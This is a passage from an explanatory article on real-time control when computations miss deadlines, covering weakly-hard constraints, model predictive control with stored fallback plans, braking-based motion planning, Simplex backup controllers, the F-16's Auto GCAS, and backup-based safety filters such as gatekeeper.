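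A drone may need both rules at once. To correct a tilt, it spins some rotors faster than others, and holding that difference would rotate it past level, as in the table. It would do better to hold the total thrust and zero the correction. Neither rule is safe in general, and the right choice depends on what the last command was for.

### How many misses a controller can take

In the first example, one miss after an on-time command does little harm under either rule. Designers can therefore allow some misses if they limit how many occur close together. A *weakly-hard constraint* is a limit of the form "at most m misses in any K consecutive periods". Bernat, Burns and Llamosí introduced the term in 2001.

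In *Global Scheduling of Weakly-Hard Real-Time Tasks using Job-Level Priority Classes*, Moyano, Hammadeh and colleagues (2024) consider such limits for the on-board computers of CALLISTO, a reusable rocket that the French, German and Japanese space agencies are developing. Its control algorithms are demanding, but the developers believe they can tolerate an occasional missed deadline. The paper's scheduler kills a late computation and can give the next one a higher priority to make a second miss less likely.

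For the first example, it is easy to check which constraints are strict enough under hold:

- With at most one miss in any two periods, the error shrinks. An on-time command followed by a miss multiplies it by −0.54.
- With at most two misses in any three periods, the error can grow without limit. The pattern of one on-time command and two misses is allowed, and each repetition multiplies the error by −1.548.
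- With at most two misses in any four periods, the error shrinks again. After two misses in a row there must be two on-time commands, and the four periods together multiply the error by about −0.46.

With zeroing, each on-time command multiplies the error by 0.3 and each miss multiplies it by 1.2, regardless of order. The error therefore shrinks over time with six misses for every on-time command, but grows with seven.

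Real machines have several quantities that affect each other, such as angles and speeds, so a matrix replaces each multiplier. One matrix describes a period with an on-time command and another describes a period with a miss. Under hold, the last command must be one of these quantities because it affects what happens next. In *Leveraging Weakly-hard Constraints for Improving System Fault Tolerance with Functional and Timing Guarantees* (2020), Liang, Wang and colleagues analyze a known, repeating pattern of misses by multiplying the matrices in the order of the pattern. The eigenvalues of the product give its growth factors, and the system is stable if they are all smaller than 1 in magnitude. Liang and colleagues use the tolerance for misses to make time for error checking. A processor can run a computation twice to detect faults, such as those caused by radiation, and run it again if the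 results differ, even if this sometimes makes the command late.

A weakly-hard constraint usually allows infinitely many patterns, and checking each matrix separately isn't enough, because two matrices that each shrink the error when repeated can make it grow when they alternate. In *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints*, Vreman, Pazzaglia and colleagues (2021) therefore draw a graph whose paths are exactly the allowed patterns. They combine it with the matrices and look for the joint spectral radius, which is the largest long-run growth factor per period that any path can produce. If this radius is below 1, the system is stable under every allowed pattern. They also prove that tightening a constraint never makes a stable system unstable, so a proof for one miss in any three periods also covers one miss in any ten.

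The joint spectral radius is usually hard to calculate exactly, so the available software gives upper and lower bounds. For a typical industrial process, these bounds were good enough to prove stability under all four combinations of rules with at most one miss in any three periods. With at most one miss in any two periods, the proof succeeded only for Skip-Next. For Kill, the lower bound was below 1 and the upper bound was above it, so they don't establish whether the system is stable.

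Stability only means that the error eventually shrinks. In the example with at most two misses in any four periods, the error first grows to about one and a half times its starting size, so the machine would hit a wall at that distance.

### Comparisons of the four combinations

In *Stability and Performance Analysis of Control Systems Subject to Bursts of Deadline Misses*, Vreman, Cervin and Maggio (2021) measured how much performance suffers and how long recovery takes. They used a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor swings a horizontal arm to keep a pendulum upright. The control period was 10 milliseconds. In each run, the controller missed 20 deadlines in a row and then met the next 480. They ran each combination 500 times and calculated a score from the deviations and the control effort, where 1 is the normal level and higher is worse.

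| Late computation | Command | Peak cost in simulation | Peak cost on the real pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill | Hold | 37.9 | 33.8 |
| Skip-Next | Hold | 46.7 | 44.0 |
| Kill | Zero | 5.9 | 4.0 |
| Skip-Next | Zero | 6.6 | 3.7 |

Zeroing the command worked far better than holding it, because any held command pushes the pendulum away from its upright position. Zeroing worked better on the real pendulum than on the simulated one, probably because friction kept the real pendulum from moving when the motor received no command.

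The opposite happened in simulations of a benchmark set of 133 industrial processes, which recovered much better under hold because the held command kept counteracting the accumulated disturbance. All of the processes were stable without control, and the disturbances drifted slowly instead of changing at random from one moment to the next. Kill was slightly better than Skip-Next, but Vreman and colleagues assumed that the software could discard a late computation perfectly and without overhead, which is difficult in practice. In both sets of tests, the choice between hold and zero mattered much more than the choice between Kill and Skip-Next.

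Vreman and colleagues conclude that designers should choose between hold and zero according to the machine and its disturbances. This seems right, although the pendulum and the industrial processes also had different types of controller, so the comparison does not show how much each difference contributed to the results.

Schenato's calculations show that the choice also depends on how performance is measured. For the system in the first example, with half of the commands lost and no penalty for control effort, the total squared error is about 3.6 under zero and 8.2 under hold, even with the best controller for each. If control effort is heavily penalized and losses are rare, hold is better, because the ideal command then changes little from one period to the next. Guo, Xu and Wang (2010), in *Zero signal and last available signal strategies comparison for H∞ control*, used a worst-case measure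 of how strongly disturbances affect the system and found that zero was never worse than hold. That result doesn't guarantee that zero does at least as well on average.

The controller can also adapt to its own missed deadlines. *Deadline-Miss-Adaptive Controller Implementation for Real-Time Control Systems* (2022) reports that this improved both performance and robustness, on a real machine and on many simulated ones.

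### Why holding or clipping can break a constraint

Many machines must also respect constraints, such as a speed limit or a minimum distance from a wall. In the lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Lee (2026) warns that holding the last command, or clipping a new one to the range the motor allows, does not in general keep a robot within its constraints.

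Lee's example of a braking cart shows why. The cart travels at 1 metre per second and can brake at up to 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 0.25 metres to stop. Suppose it is 0.30 metres from the line it must not cross, and its last command was to keep a constant speed. If the controller is then a tenth of a second late, the cart moves 0.10 metres closer. It has 0.20 metres left, and no command can stop it in time. Zeroing the command has the same effect as holding it here, because the command is an acceleration and zero acceleration means constant speed.

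Clipping causes a similar problem. Suppose a plan relies on the cart braking at 3 metres per second squared to stop within 0.17 metres. If software clips the command to 2, the motor's limit, the cart needs 0.25 metres. An optimiser given that limit could have planned to brake earlier.

*Interaction Dynamics MPC for Knee Rehabilitation Exoskeletons* (2026) describes simulations of a powered knee brace whose optimiser had to respect limits on torque, knee angle and speed. When no solution met all the limits, the software ignored those on angle and speed and clipped the torque. This never happened with a torque limit of 60 newton metres, but it happened in 17.7% of control steps with a limit of 40 and in 49.7% with a limit of 20. The knee then ran into its end stop at up to 8.1 radians per second. The optimiser had not run out of time, but the fallback dropped the angle and speed limits in just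 the situations for which they had been added. A simpler controller that always clipped its commands never drove the knee into the end stop, so clipping alone does not explain the failure.

Late computations can also cluster at difficult moments. *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller Comparisons* (2026) tested an optimising controller for a simulated drone making an abrupt change of position. With computing times from a small Raspberry Pi computer, 16 or 17 of the first 190 or so computations were late. These came just after the change, when an old command is least likely to fit. Limiting how many steps the optimiser could take, with a simpler controller as the fallback, removed the deadline failures. The test covered only one manoeuvre on one computer. A limit that is too low could also leave the optimiser without a usable answer.

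Lee recommends checking every command before use and specifying in advance what the robot does if the check fails or the command is late. The robot could follow the rest of an earlier plan known to be safe, switch to a backup controller, or make a controlled stop, though none of these is safe from every state.

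## Plans that carry their own safe ending

When a new plan is late, a machine can follow the rest of its old one, but only until that plan ends. A plan that covers the next second and ends at full speed in front of a wall leaves the machine about to crash. Designers can prevent this by requiring every plan to end in a state where the machine can stay, such as standing still in a clear spot. If replanning fails, the machine follows the old plan to its end and waits there.

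The requirement applies only to plans that the machine carries out, so the planner can consider others along the way. Similarly, SafeRTS moves an agent only along paths that lead to a safe state. Control engineers have worked out the mathematics for a method called model predictive control.

### Model predictive control

In *model predictive control* (MPC), the controller measures the machine's state and uses a model to optimise a sequence of commands for a fixed number of future steps, called the horizon. It sends only the first command, then measures again and optimises a new sequence that reaches one step further. The remaining commands in the old sequence normally go unused, but they are available if the next optimisation fails.

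A controller with a short horizon can fail to account for what happens later. Lee gives the example of an unstable system whose error grows by a constant factor at each step unless a command counteracts it. Suppose the controller looks one step ahead and its cost includes only the current error and the size of the command. No command can change the current error, so the command that minimises the cost is always zero. The error then grows without limit, even though the controller finds the optimal command at every step. Adding a cost on the error at the end of the horizon prevents this if its weight is large enough. For an error that grows by 20% per step, that weight must be more than a fifth of the weight on the command.

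Designers therefore often add three things to the end of the horizon:

- The *terminal set* is a set of states in which every plan must end.
- The *terminal controller* is a simple rule, written κ, that gives a command for each state in this set. It must respect all constraints and keep the system in the set.
- The *terminal cost*, written F, estimates the cost of everything after the horizon. Under the terminal controller, it must fall in each step by at least the cost of that step.

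For linear systems, a standard formula from optimal control gives a suitable terminal controller and cost. The designer must then find a set small enough that the controller respects the constraints everywhere in it. For a nonlinear robot, Lee recommends this method only as a starting point, because all three properties must hold for the robot's actual dynamics.

### The shifted candidate

Suppose the controller has a plan of n commands, u₀ to uₙ₋₁, which takes the system from its current state x₀ through the predicted states x₁ to xₙ. The plan respects all constraints, and xₙ is in the terminal set. If ℓ(x, u) is the cost of one step, which is zero only at the target, the total cost of the plan is

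J = ℓ(x₀, u₀) + ℓ(x₁, u₁) + … + ℓ(xₙ₋₁, uₙ₋₁) + F(xₙ)

The controller sends u₀. If the model is exact, the system moves to x₁. The controller can now construct a new plan without any optimisation, by dropping the command it has just sent and adding the terminal controller's command at the end:

u₁, u₂, …, uₙ₋₁, κ(xₙ)

This *shifted candidate* is feasible, meaning it respects all constraints. The states x₁ to xₙ were already acceptable in the old plan, and the terminal controller takes the system from xₙ to xₙ₊₁, which is also in the terminal set.

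The candidate also costs less than the old plan. It saves the cost of the first step, adds the cost of a new last step, and replaces the old terminal cost with a new one:

J′ = J − ℓ(x₀, u₀) + [ℓ(xₙ, κ(xₙ)) + F(xₙ₊₁) − F(xₙ)]

The terminal cost falls by at least the cost of the new step, so the expression in square brackets is never positive. Therefore

J′ ≤ J − ℓ(x₀, u₀)

If the controller adopts the candidate, or any feasible plan with no higher cost, the total cost falls by at least ℓ(x₀, u₀) at every step. The total can't fall below zero, so the cost of each step shrinks towards zero and the system approaches its target.

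This argument doesn't require an optimal plan, a point Scokaert, Mayne and Rawlings made in a 1999 paper on suboptimal MPC. The solver may stop whenever time runs out, as long as the controller keeps the candidate unless the new plan is feasible and has no higher cost. The cost condition is needed because a plan can respect every constraint and still have a higher cost than the candidate, so the phrase "feasibility implies stability" in the paper's title is too strong if taken literally.

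The unstable system from the section on held commands is an example. Its error x becomes 1.2x + u in the next step. The motor limits u to between −0.9 and 0.9, each step has a cost of x² + u², and the terminal controller is u = −0.9x. This controller stays within the motor's limits if x is between −1 and 1, so that range can be the terminal set. A terminal cost of 2x² works because, under this controller, it falls in each step by at least that step's cost. The system starts with an error of 2, and the solver produces a plan of two commands, then fails in every later step.

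| Step | Error | Plan in force | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.9, −0.9 | 9.49 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −0.9, −0.81 | 4.67 |
| 3 | 0.9 | −0.81, −0.24 | 1.61 |
| 4 | 0.27 | −0.24, −0.07 | 0.15 |

The plan brings the error into the terminal set, where the terminal controller gradually takes over. If the controller had instead held the last command of −0.9, the error would have gone from 0.9 to 0.18, then to −0.68 and −1.72.

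### A condition near the target, and a test without a solver

A plan can satisfy the falling-cost inequality and still take a system that is already very close to its target far away and back again, so a tiny initial error could lead to a large excursion. *Suboptimal nonlinear model predictive control with input move-blocking* (Makarow, Rösmann and Bertram, 2021) describes the usual remedy. Once the system is in the terminal set, the controller also computes a plan that uses the terminal controller for every step. If this plan's cost is no higher than the shifted candidate's, it becomes the stored plan. This forces the commands to become small as the system approaches its target.

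Makarow and colleagues studied making the optimisation smaller by having the solver choose one command for a whole block of steps. A shifted plan usually doesn't fit the blocks, so the solver cannot start from it and may not find a plan as good. Their simplest controller keeps the shifted plan in a buffer and uses it whenever the solver fails to find one as good. In a simulated oscillator with a horizon of 80 steps and only two blocks, the controller used the stored plan in most steps.

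In a second version, the solver starts from the stored plan and adds corrections in blocks. When Makarow and colleagues allowed the solver zero iterations, the controller only followed its stored plan, and the cost still fell as the theory requires. With three iterations per step and 16 blocks, the controller performed nearly as well as with a full optimisation of all 80 commands.

All of this depends on having a first plan to shift, so the machine should not start moving until the solver has found a feasible one.

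Some fast controllers skip the comparison and instead keep a running estimate of the best plan, which they improve by a few solver iterations in each step. Their guarantees are more limited. Liao-McPherson, Nicotra and Kolmanovsky (2019), in *Time Distributed Optimization for Model Predictive Control*, prove that the system reaches its target if it starts close enough to it and the first estimate is accurate enough. Karapetyan, Balta and colleagues (2023), in *On the Finite-Time Behavior of Suboptimal Linear Model Predictive Control*, give a minimum number of iterations per step above which a linear system with limits on its commands is stable. The solver's remaining error disturbs the machine, and the machine's movement makes the estimate outdated, so each round of iterations must remove enough of the error. For example, if no more than a tenth of the error may remain, a solver that halves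 it in each iteration needs four iterations. If time runs out after two, the guarantee does not apply, whereas a controller with a stored candidate needs no iterations for its guarantee.

### Making every intermediate plan usable

Many solvers produce unusable plans before they reach a good one. In one common approach, the solver adjusts the commands and the predicted states separately, and Lee points out that until it has finished, the commands may not produce those states. Interrupting the solver before then wastes all the work done in that step. Robust-to-early-termination MPC avoids this by keeping every intermediate plan feasible.

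In *Practical Considerations for Implementing Robust-to-Early Termination Model Predictive Control*, Amiri and Hosseinzadeh (2025) start each computation from the shifted candidate and improve it in small steps. The function that guides these steps includes a barrier term, which grows without limit as the plan approaches the edge of the constraints and so keeps the plan from crossing it.

This works perfectly only if the plan changes continuously. A computer changes it in steps, and a large step can cross the barrier. Amiri and Hosseinzadeh therefore calculate a new step size for each iteration from the distance between the current plan and each constraint. The steps are large when the plan is far from all constraints and small when it is near one, so none crosses the barrier. They prove that every intermediate plan then respects the constraints. The plans also converge to the best one under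 slightly tightened constraints, unless the step size drops to zero.

The tests used a model of a small commercial drone, with a control period of 0.2 seconds and a horizon of ten steps. They compared the method with fixed step sizes in 1,000 simulated runs from random starting positions.

| Step-size setting | Constraint violations |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.05 | 85.2% |
| 0.005 | 48.9% |
| Almost zero | 0% |
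| Recalculated in each iteration | 0% |

The almost-zero setting was safe because it hardly changed the starting plan, so the drone in effect flew on the terminal controller. With the recalculated step size, performance was less than 0.3% worse than the optimal controller's when the computation was stopped after half the control period. In a flight with a real drone, the time available varied from step to step and allowed 37 iterations on average, and the drone stayed within its constraints throughout. The computation ran on a powerful desktop computer, so the test did not measure how many iterations a small onboard processor could complete.

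The method assumes a linear model and constraints that form a convex region. If an intermediate plan gets too close to a constraint, the step size can fall to zero and the plan stops improving until the next control period. Keeping every intermediate plan feasible also does not ensure that the cost falls, because a feasible plan can have a higher cost than the candidate. Amiri and Hosseinzadeh mention an acceptance test that uses the shifted plan if the computation has not converged. Comparing costs directly would serve the same purpose and reject fewer useful plans.

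*Iterative State- and Control-Dependent Model Predictive Control* (Kamaldar, 2026) extends the guarantee for early stopping to a method for nonlinear systems. Doubling the terminal cost, while leaving the terminal controller unchanged, provides a margin for the nonlinear effects that the linear formula ignores. The method also allows for computation time. While the machine carries out one command, the controller works on the next, starting from the state that the model predicts for the end of the current interval. Because the current command is already fixed, the optimisation cannot change this starting state.

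### Braking as the ending

For a vehicle among obstacles, the natural ending is to brake to a stop, so the plan doesn't have to reach the goal. In *partial motion planning*, which Petti and Fraichard proposed in 2005, the planner explores possible motions for a fixed time, returns the best partial trajectory it has found, and extends it in the next cycle.

A partial trajectory can be free of collisions and still end in what Fraichard and Asama call an *inevitable collision state*, from which every possible motion eventually leads to a collision. The car on the narrow track in the earlier example was already in such a state because it was going too fast to stop before the wall.

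Checking every possible motion from every state would take far too long, so the planner checks only the last state of a collision-free trajectory. This is enough because, as in SafeRTS, every state that leads to a safe one is safe too. The planner also needs to find only one motion from that last state that avoids a collision, and braking is usually the easiest to check. A planner that checks only braking, however, rejects some safe states, in which the vehicle could swerve around an obstacle but not stop in time.

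A cart that travels at 2 metres per second, brakes at 2 metres per second squared and replans every 0.5 seconds covers 1 metre during each planning cycle. Its stopping distance is also 1 metre, given by v²/(2a), where v is the speed and a is the deceleration. To keep its speed for another cycle, the cart therefore needs 2 clear metres ahead when it adopts the plan.

Suppose a wall stands 4.5 metres from the start. The cart sets off with a plan to drive 1 metre and then brake, stopping at 2 metres. During each cycle, the planner tries to add another metre at full speed before the braking.

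| Time | Cart's position | Stopping point of the new plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 s | 0 to 1 m | 3 m | Cart adopts the new plan |
| 0.5 to 1 s | 1 to 2 m | 4 m | Cart adopts the new plan |
| 1 to 1.5 s | 2 to 3 m | 5 m, beyond the wall | Cart keeps the old plan |
| 1.5 to 2.5 s | 3 to 4 m | No new plan | Cart brakes and stops |

If the planner crashes during the second cycle, the cart drives on to 2 metres, brakes and stops at 3 metres. The software doesn't have to detect the crash, because the cart brakes unless a new plan arrives. Other designs rely on a separate monitor to trigger the switch to a fallback. The planner also needs data on what is more than 2 metres ahead, because at the start of each cycle, the stopping point of the plan it is working on is 3 metres away.

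With this kind of plan, slow computation costs speed instead of safety. If T is the length of a cycle, the cart needs a clear distance of

vT + v²/2a

With 2 clear metres each time it adopts a plan, it can travel at 2 metres per second. If each planning cycle took a full second, it would have to slow to about 1.5 metres per second, and with cycles of a tenth of a second it could travel at about 2.6. A designer can therefore calculate how much speed a faster processor would gain.

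A cart whose plans had no safe ending could keep accepting them until it was too late to stop. Lee's formulation of a braking cart requires only that each predicted position up to the horizon is far enough from the wall. With a horizon of 0.5 seconds, a cart travelling at 2 metres per second, 1.2 metres from the wall, would accept a plan to continue at full speed. At the end of that plan, it would be 0.2 metres from the wall and need 1 metre to stop.

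### What breaks the guarantee

The proofs assume that the machine does what the model predicts. If the floor is wet and the cart can brake at only 1.5 metres per second squared, it needs 1.33 metres to stop instead of 1. An error in measured speed has a similar effect. A cart that is actually travelling at 2.2 metres per second covers 1.1 metres per cycle and needs 1.21 metres to stop. In both cases, a plan that should have stopped the cart 0.2 metres from the wall ends in a collision.

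The example with the unstable system is just as sensitive. Suppose a disturbance leaves the error at 1.6 in step 2 instead of the predicted 1.5. The next command of −0.9 reduces it to 1.02, just outside the terminal set. The terminal controller would then apply a command of −0.918, which is more than the motor allows. Two commands of −0.9 would still bring the error into the terminal set, but the solver now has to find that plan, and the shifted candidate no longer guarantees that one exists.

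This problem gets worse if the solver fails several times in a row. Until the terminal controller takes over, the machine follows commands based on an old measurement, without correcting for what has happened since. Robust versions of MPC reserve a margin for such errors. They surround the planned path with a region that contains the largest expected deviation, use a simple feedback rule to keep the machine inside it, and tighten the constraints by the region's size. The guarantee then holds for disturbances up to the size the designer assumed.

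The planner also usually checks constraints only at certain moments. If it checked the cart's position every 0.5 seconds, the checks would be 1 metre apart at full speed, and it could miss a narrow post between them. Lee recommends checking clearance between these moments too.

Other moving agents are harder to deal with, because the safety of the ending depends on predicting where they will be. The cart takes 1.5 seconds to carry out a plan and come to a stop. Someone walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers 2.25 metres in that time, so the cart needs 4.25 clear metres to be sure of stopping before they meet. In a crowded corridor, it might never have that much room at full speed. Even after the cart has stopped, someone can still run into it. Roboticists use the term *passive safety* for the weaker guarantee that the robot will already be standing still if there is a collision.

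Standing still may be dangerous. A car can follow its plan correctly and still brake to a stop on a level crossing. The planner can avoid this only if the designer has excluded such places from the allowed endings. Some machines, such as fixed-wing aircraft, cannot stop at all and need a different ending. An aircraft could circle at a safe altitude with enough fuel to continue, though this is safe only for a limited time.

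### Stored recovery plans in a warehouse

When many robots share a space, a robot that stops safely may block the others. If they all wait for one another to move, they avoid collisions but get no work done. *Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Eder, Emmanouil and colleagues, 2026) describes a warehouse routing algorithm whose stored plans prevent this deadlock. AI coding agents developed the algorithm in simulations of real warehouses run by the logistics company KNAPP.

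Before the robots start, the algorithm chooses a network of positions on the warehouse floor, with at least one more position than there are robots. When all the robots are in this network, any of them can reach any position if the others shift into the vacant ones, as in a sliding puzzle. The algorithm allows a new motion only if it is free of collisions and there is a recovery plan that would bring all the robots back into the network. If the algorithm doesn't find such a plan within a time limit, it rejects the new motion and keeps the old recovery plan, much as the cart keeps its old braking plan.

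The robots carry out the recovery plan when progress stalls, not when computing time runs out, and progress can stall even when every computation finishes on time. The algorithm tracks which active delivery goal is the oldest. If a goal has been the oldest for longer than a set time, the algorithm stops normal routing and lets all current motions finish. It then uses the recovery plan to bring the robots back into the network and moves the delayed robot to its goal while the others make way.

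Eder and colleagues prove that the robots never collide and that they reach every goal in finite time unless the dispatcher withdraws or replaces it. This requires that the area each moving robot sweeps neither overlaps the area swept by another moving robot nor contains a stationary one. The motions are therefore safe however long each takes, whereas the cart's plan depends on exact timing.

The requirement can be very restrictive if the planner applies it crudely. The first version moved the robots almost one at a time and completed hardly any orders. Letting robots move at the same time, provided they preserved a way back, raised throughput to about 350 orders per hour. After further improvements to the routing, 65 simulated robots completed 775 orders per hour, compared with 488 for KNAPP's own software.

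The proof assumes that every motion finishes eventually, so it does not cover a robot that breaks down in an aisle. If the algorithm cannot construct the next step of its fallback, it stops with an error instead of returning to normal routing.

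## Backup controllers and the monitors that call them

A stored safe ending is available only if the planner builds one into every plan, and many controllers don't. A neural network may output only the next command, and a human pilot has no stored plan that a computer could continue. A machine controlled in either way can still have a safe fallback if a second, simpler controller is ready to take over and a monitor decides when it should.

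### The Simplex architecture

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, credit this idea to the computer scientist Lui Sha, a member of their team, who introduced it as the *Simplex architecture*. It has three parts:

- The main controller does the task well, but nobody has verified that it is safe.
- The backup controller is simpler and usually performs worse, but engineers have verified that it keeps the machine safe if it takes over in time.
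- The decision module checks each command from the main controller. It hands control to the backup if the command would, within one time step, take the machine to a state from which the backup might fail.

The decision module has to call the backup controller while the backup can still succeed. Checking that the next state violates no limit isn't enough, because that state might already be an inevitable collision state.

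With this arrangement, the safety argument depends on the backup and the decision module, which are much simpler than the main controller. Engineers don't have to repeat that argument when someone retrains or replaces the main controller. The backup takes over whether the main controller is late, has no answer or proposes something dangerous.

### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The US Air Force has used such a system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on its F-16 fighters since late 2014. The main controller is the pilot. The backup always performs the same manoeuvre, rolling the aircraft until its wings are level and then pulling up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity). The software continually predicts the path this manoeuvre would follow from the aircraft's current state, and takes over when that path comes within a safety margin of the terrain on its stored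 map.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes an incident in May 2016 in which a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under 10 seconds. The instructor, in another aircraft, radioed three times for the student to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It did not need to detect whether the pilot was unconscious, disoriented or busy.

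A manoeuvre calculated for each situation might lose less height, but a fixed one needs little computing power, and engineers can verify it in advance. Pilots also trust it more because they learn the same manoeuvre in training.

The developers ranked preventing collisions below doing no harm and not interfering, in that order. Auto GCAS therefore does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. If it acted on faulty navigation data, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre or turn the system off.

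To avoid interfering, the system has to wait until an alert pilot would already have pulled up. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the developers decided that an activation does not count as a nuisance if it comes in the last 1.5 seconds during which the manoeuvre would still clear the ground. One pilot thought that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off, which would leave them with no protection.

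According to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, the tests that ended in 2010 included 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a page by one of the system's developers, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. It also says that three quarters of F-16 fatalities happen when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, and that the system can prevent 98% of these.

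NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch again cited the figure of at least 13 pilots saved in December 2026, when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system. Lockheed Martin's page gives the same figure next to plans for 2019 and 2020, so the count may be out of date. It also leaves out aircraft that hit the ground despite the system. Military users still seem convinced, as Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will add it to two more types of aircraft.

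### Recoverable sets and backup policies

A decision module needs an exact definition of the states from which the backup succeeds. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, give one that covers several methods. Let C be the set of states that violate no limit. Within C there is a smaller terminal set, S₀, where the machine can remain, much like the terminal set in predictive control. If the backup starts from state x, let φ(t, x) be the state it reaches after time t. The *recoverable set* for a time limit T is then

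R(T) = {x : φ(t, x) is in C for all t from 0 to T, and φ(T, x) is in S₀}

In words, the backup brings the machine from any of these states into the terminal set within time T, without violating a limit on the way. A controller counts as a backup policy for S₀ if it meets two conditions:

- Once the machine is in S₀, the controller keeps it there.
- R(T) includes all states close enough to S₀, so the controller can bring the machine back after a small disturbance.

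For the braking cart from the previous section, the backup policy is to brake at 2 metres per second squared, and S₀ is the set of states in which the cart is stationary in front of the wall. At speed v, the cart needs v²/4 metres to stop. A state is recoverable if the wall is further away than this stopping distance and T is long enough for the cart to stop.

Engineers can calculate the recoverable set in advance, or the machine can simulate the backup from its current state and see whether it succeeds. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the first method needs less computing during operation but becomes intractable for complex machines. Simulation is usually feasible and adapts more easily to a changing environment, but small errors in the model have more effect the further ahead the machine simulates. Engineers can combine the two methods by calculating a larger terminal set in advance,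 which shortens the simulation.

### Three safety filters

Kim and colleagues compare three safety filters that use a backup policy in different ways. They call the main controller's behaviour the nominal policy. Two of the filters depend on whether the machine can follow the nominal policy for s seconds and then switch to the backup. Such a motion is valid if it stays in C throughout and ends in S₀.

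*Model predictive shielding* tests a single value of s, the time until the next check. If the motion is valid, the nominal policy stays in control until then. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately.

*Gatekeeper* tests many values of s, up to a maximum such as 10 seconds, and stores the largest valid one. The nominal policy stays in control if this value is greater than zero. The check is necessary because a nominal trajectory may itself violate a limit or end where a later violation is unavoidable, as *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) points out.

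A *backup control barrier function* corrects the command instead of switching controllers. It simulates the backup from the current state and finds the smallest safety margin along the way, h. It then looks for the command closest to the nominal one that does not let this margin shrink too fast. In a simple version, the rule is

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. When h is large, the margin may shrink quickly. When h reaches zero, it may not shrink at all, so the backup always remains available.

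For the cart, h is the distance that would be left between it and the wall after braking. If d is the current distance to the wall, then h = d − v²/4. With an acceleration of a, this margin shrinks at a rate of v(1 + a/2), so the rule becomes

a ≤ 2(αh/v − 1)

Suppose the cart travels at 2 metres per second, its nominal policy keeps that speed, the filters run every 0.5 seconds, and α is 2. The table gives each filter's decision at several distances from the wall.

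| Distance to wall | Model predictive shielding | Gatekeeper | Backup barrier function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 m | Continue for 0.5 s | Continue for up to 1.5 s | No correction |
| 3.5 m | Continue for 0.5 s | Continue for up to 1 s | No correction |
| 2.5 m | Continue for 0.5 s | Continue for up to 0.5 s | No correction |
| 1.5 m | Brake at 2 m/s² | Brake at 2 m/s² | Brake at 1 m/s² |

The barrier function brakes gently at first and harder as the margin shrinks, which is easier on passengers and machinery than a sudden switch. However, it has to solve an optimisation problem in every control period. Shielding and gatekeeper make the same decisions here because the wall doesn't move, so if braking after half a second is too late, braking after a full second is too. This isn't always true when obstacles move.

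### What happens when no new check is made

A safety filter must also finish its computation by a deadline. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) warn that a barrier function's guarantee can fail if its optimiser is late. They add that it is hard to guarantee a small processor will always predict the machine's possible future states in time.

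If gatekeeper completes no new check during a control period, it subtracts the length of that period from the stored time. When no time is left, the backup starts. Suppose gatekeeper checks the cart when it is 4.5 metres from the wall and never completes another check.

| Time since the check | Nominal time left | Distance to wall | What the cart does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.5 s | 4.5 m | Follows the nominal policy |
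| 0.5 s | 1 s | 3.5 m | Follows the nominal policy |
| 1 s | 0.5 s | 2.5 m | Follows the nominal policy |
| 1.5 s | 0 s | 1.5 m | Starts to brake |
| 2.5 s | 0 s | 0.5 m | Stands still |

Under Gatekeeper, the nominal policy can keep running only for a limited time, which each successful check renews. Gatekeeper is therefore a timeout rule as well as a safety rule. As with a stored braking plan, the software doesn't have to detect the failure.

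An ordinary timeout has a fixed length. A 3-second timeout would let the cart hit the wall, and a half-second timeout would make it brake in an empty hall whenever a check was slightly late. Gatekeeper's timeout depends on the situation. In the empty hall, the cart could continue for the longest time that gatekeeper tests, but near the wall it would have to brake almost immediately.

The permission covers only the motion that gatekeeper simulated. If the main controller then changes its plan, or a person steps in front of the cart, the remaining time may be wrong. The countdown must keep running even if the rest of the software fails, so it should not share a processor with a planner that might freeze it.

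### Checking commands instead of verifying the backup

For many machines, engineers have no backup controller they can verify in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this verification with checks during operation, so both the main controller and the backup can be neural networks or optimisers that sometimes make mistakes.

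1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The backup controller produces a sequence that begins with this command and is meant to end safely.
3. The decision module simulates the sequence. If it is permanently safe, it replaces the sequence in storage.
4. The machine carries out the first command of the stored sequence, and the module removes it from storage. If only one command is left, the module keeps it and the machine repeats it.

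A sequence of commands is permanently safe if the machine stays within its limits while following it and then repeating the last command forever. A car's sequence might steer it to the side of the road and end with the brakes on. A sequence for a group of aircraft might end with them flying in circles that don't intersect, which gives people time to intervene.

If the check takes too long, the decision module abandons it and the machine continues with the stored sequence. The same happens if a controller gets stuck in an infinite loop. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the machine is always safe if it starts with a permanently safe sequence and the decision module never accepts an unsafe one. The reasoning is much the same as for the shifted candidate in predictive control.

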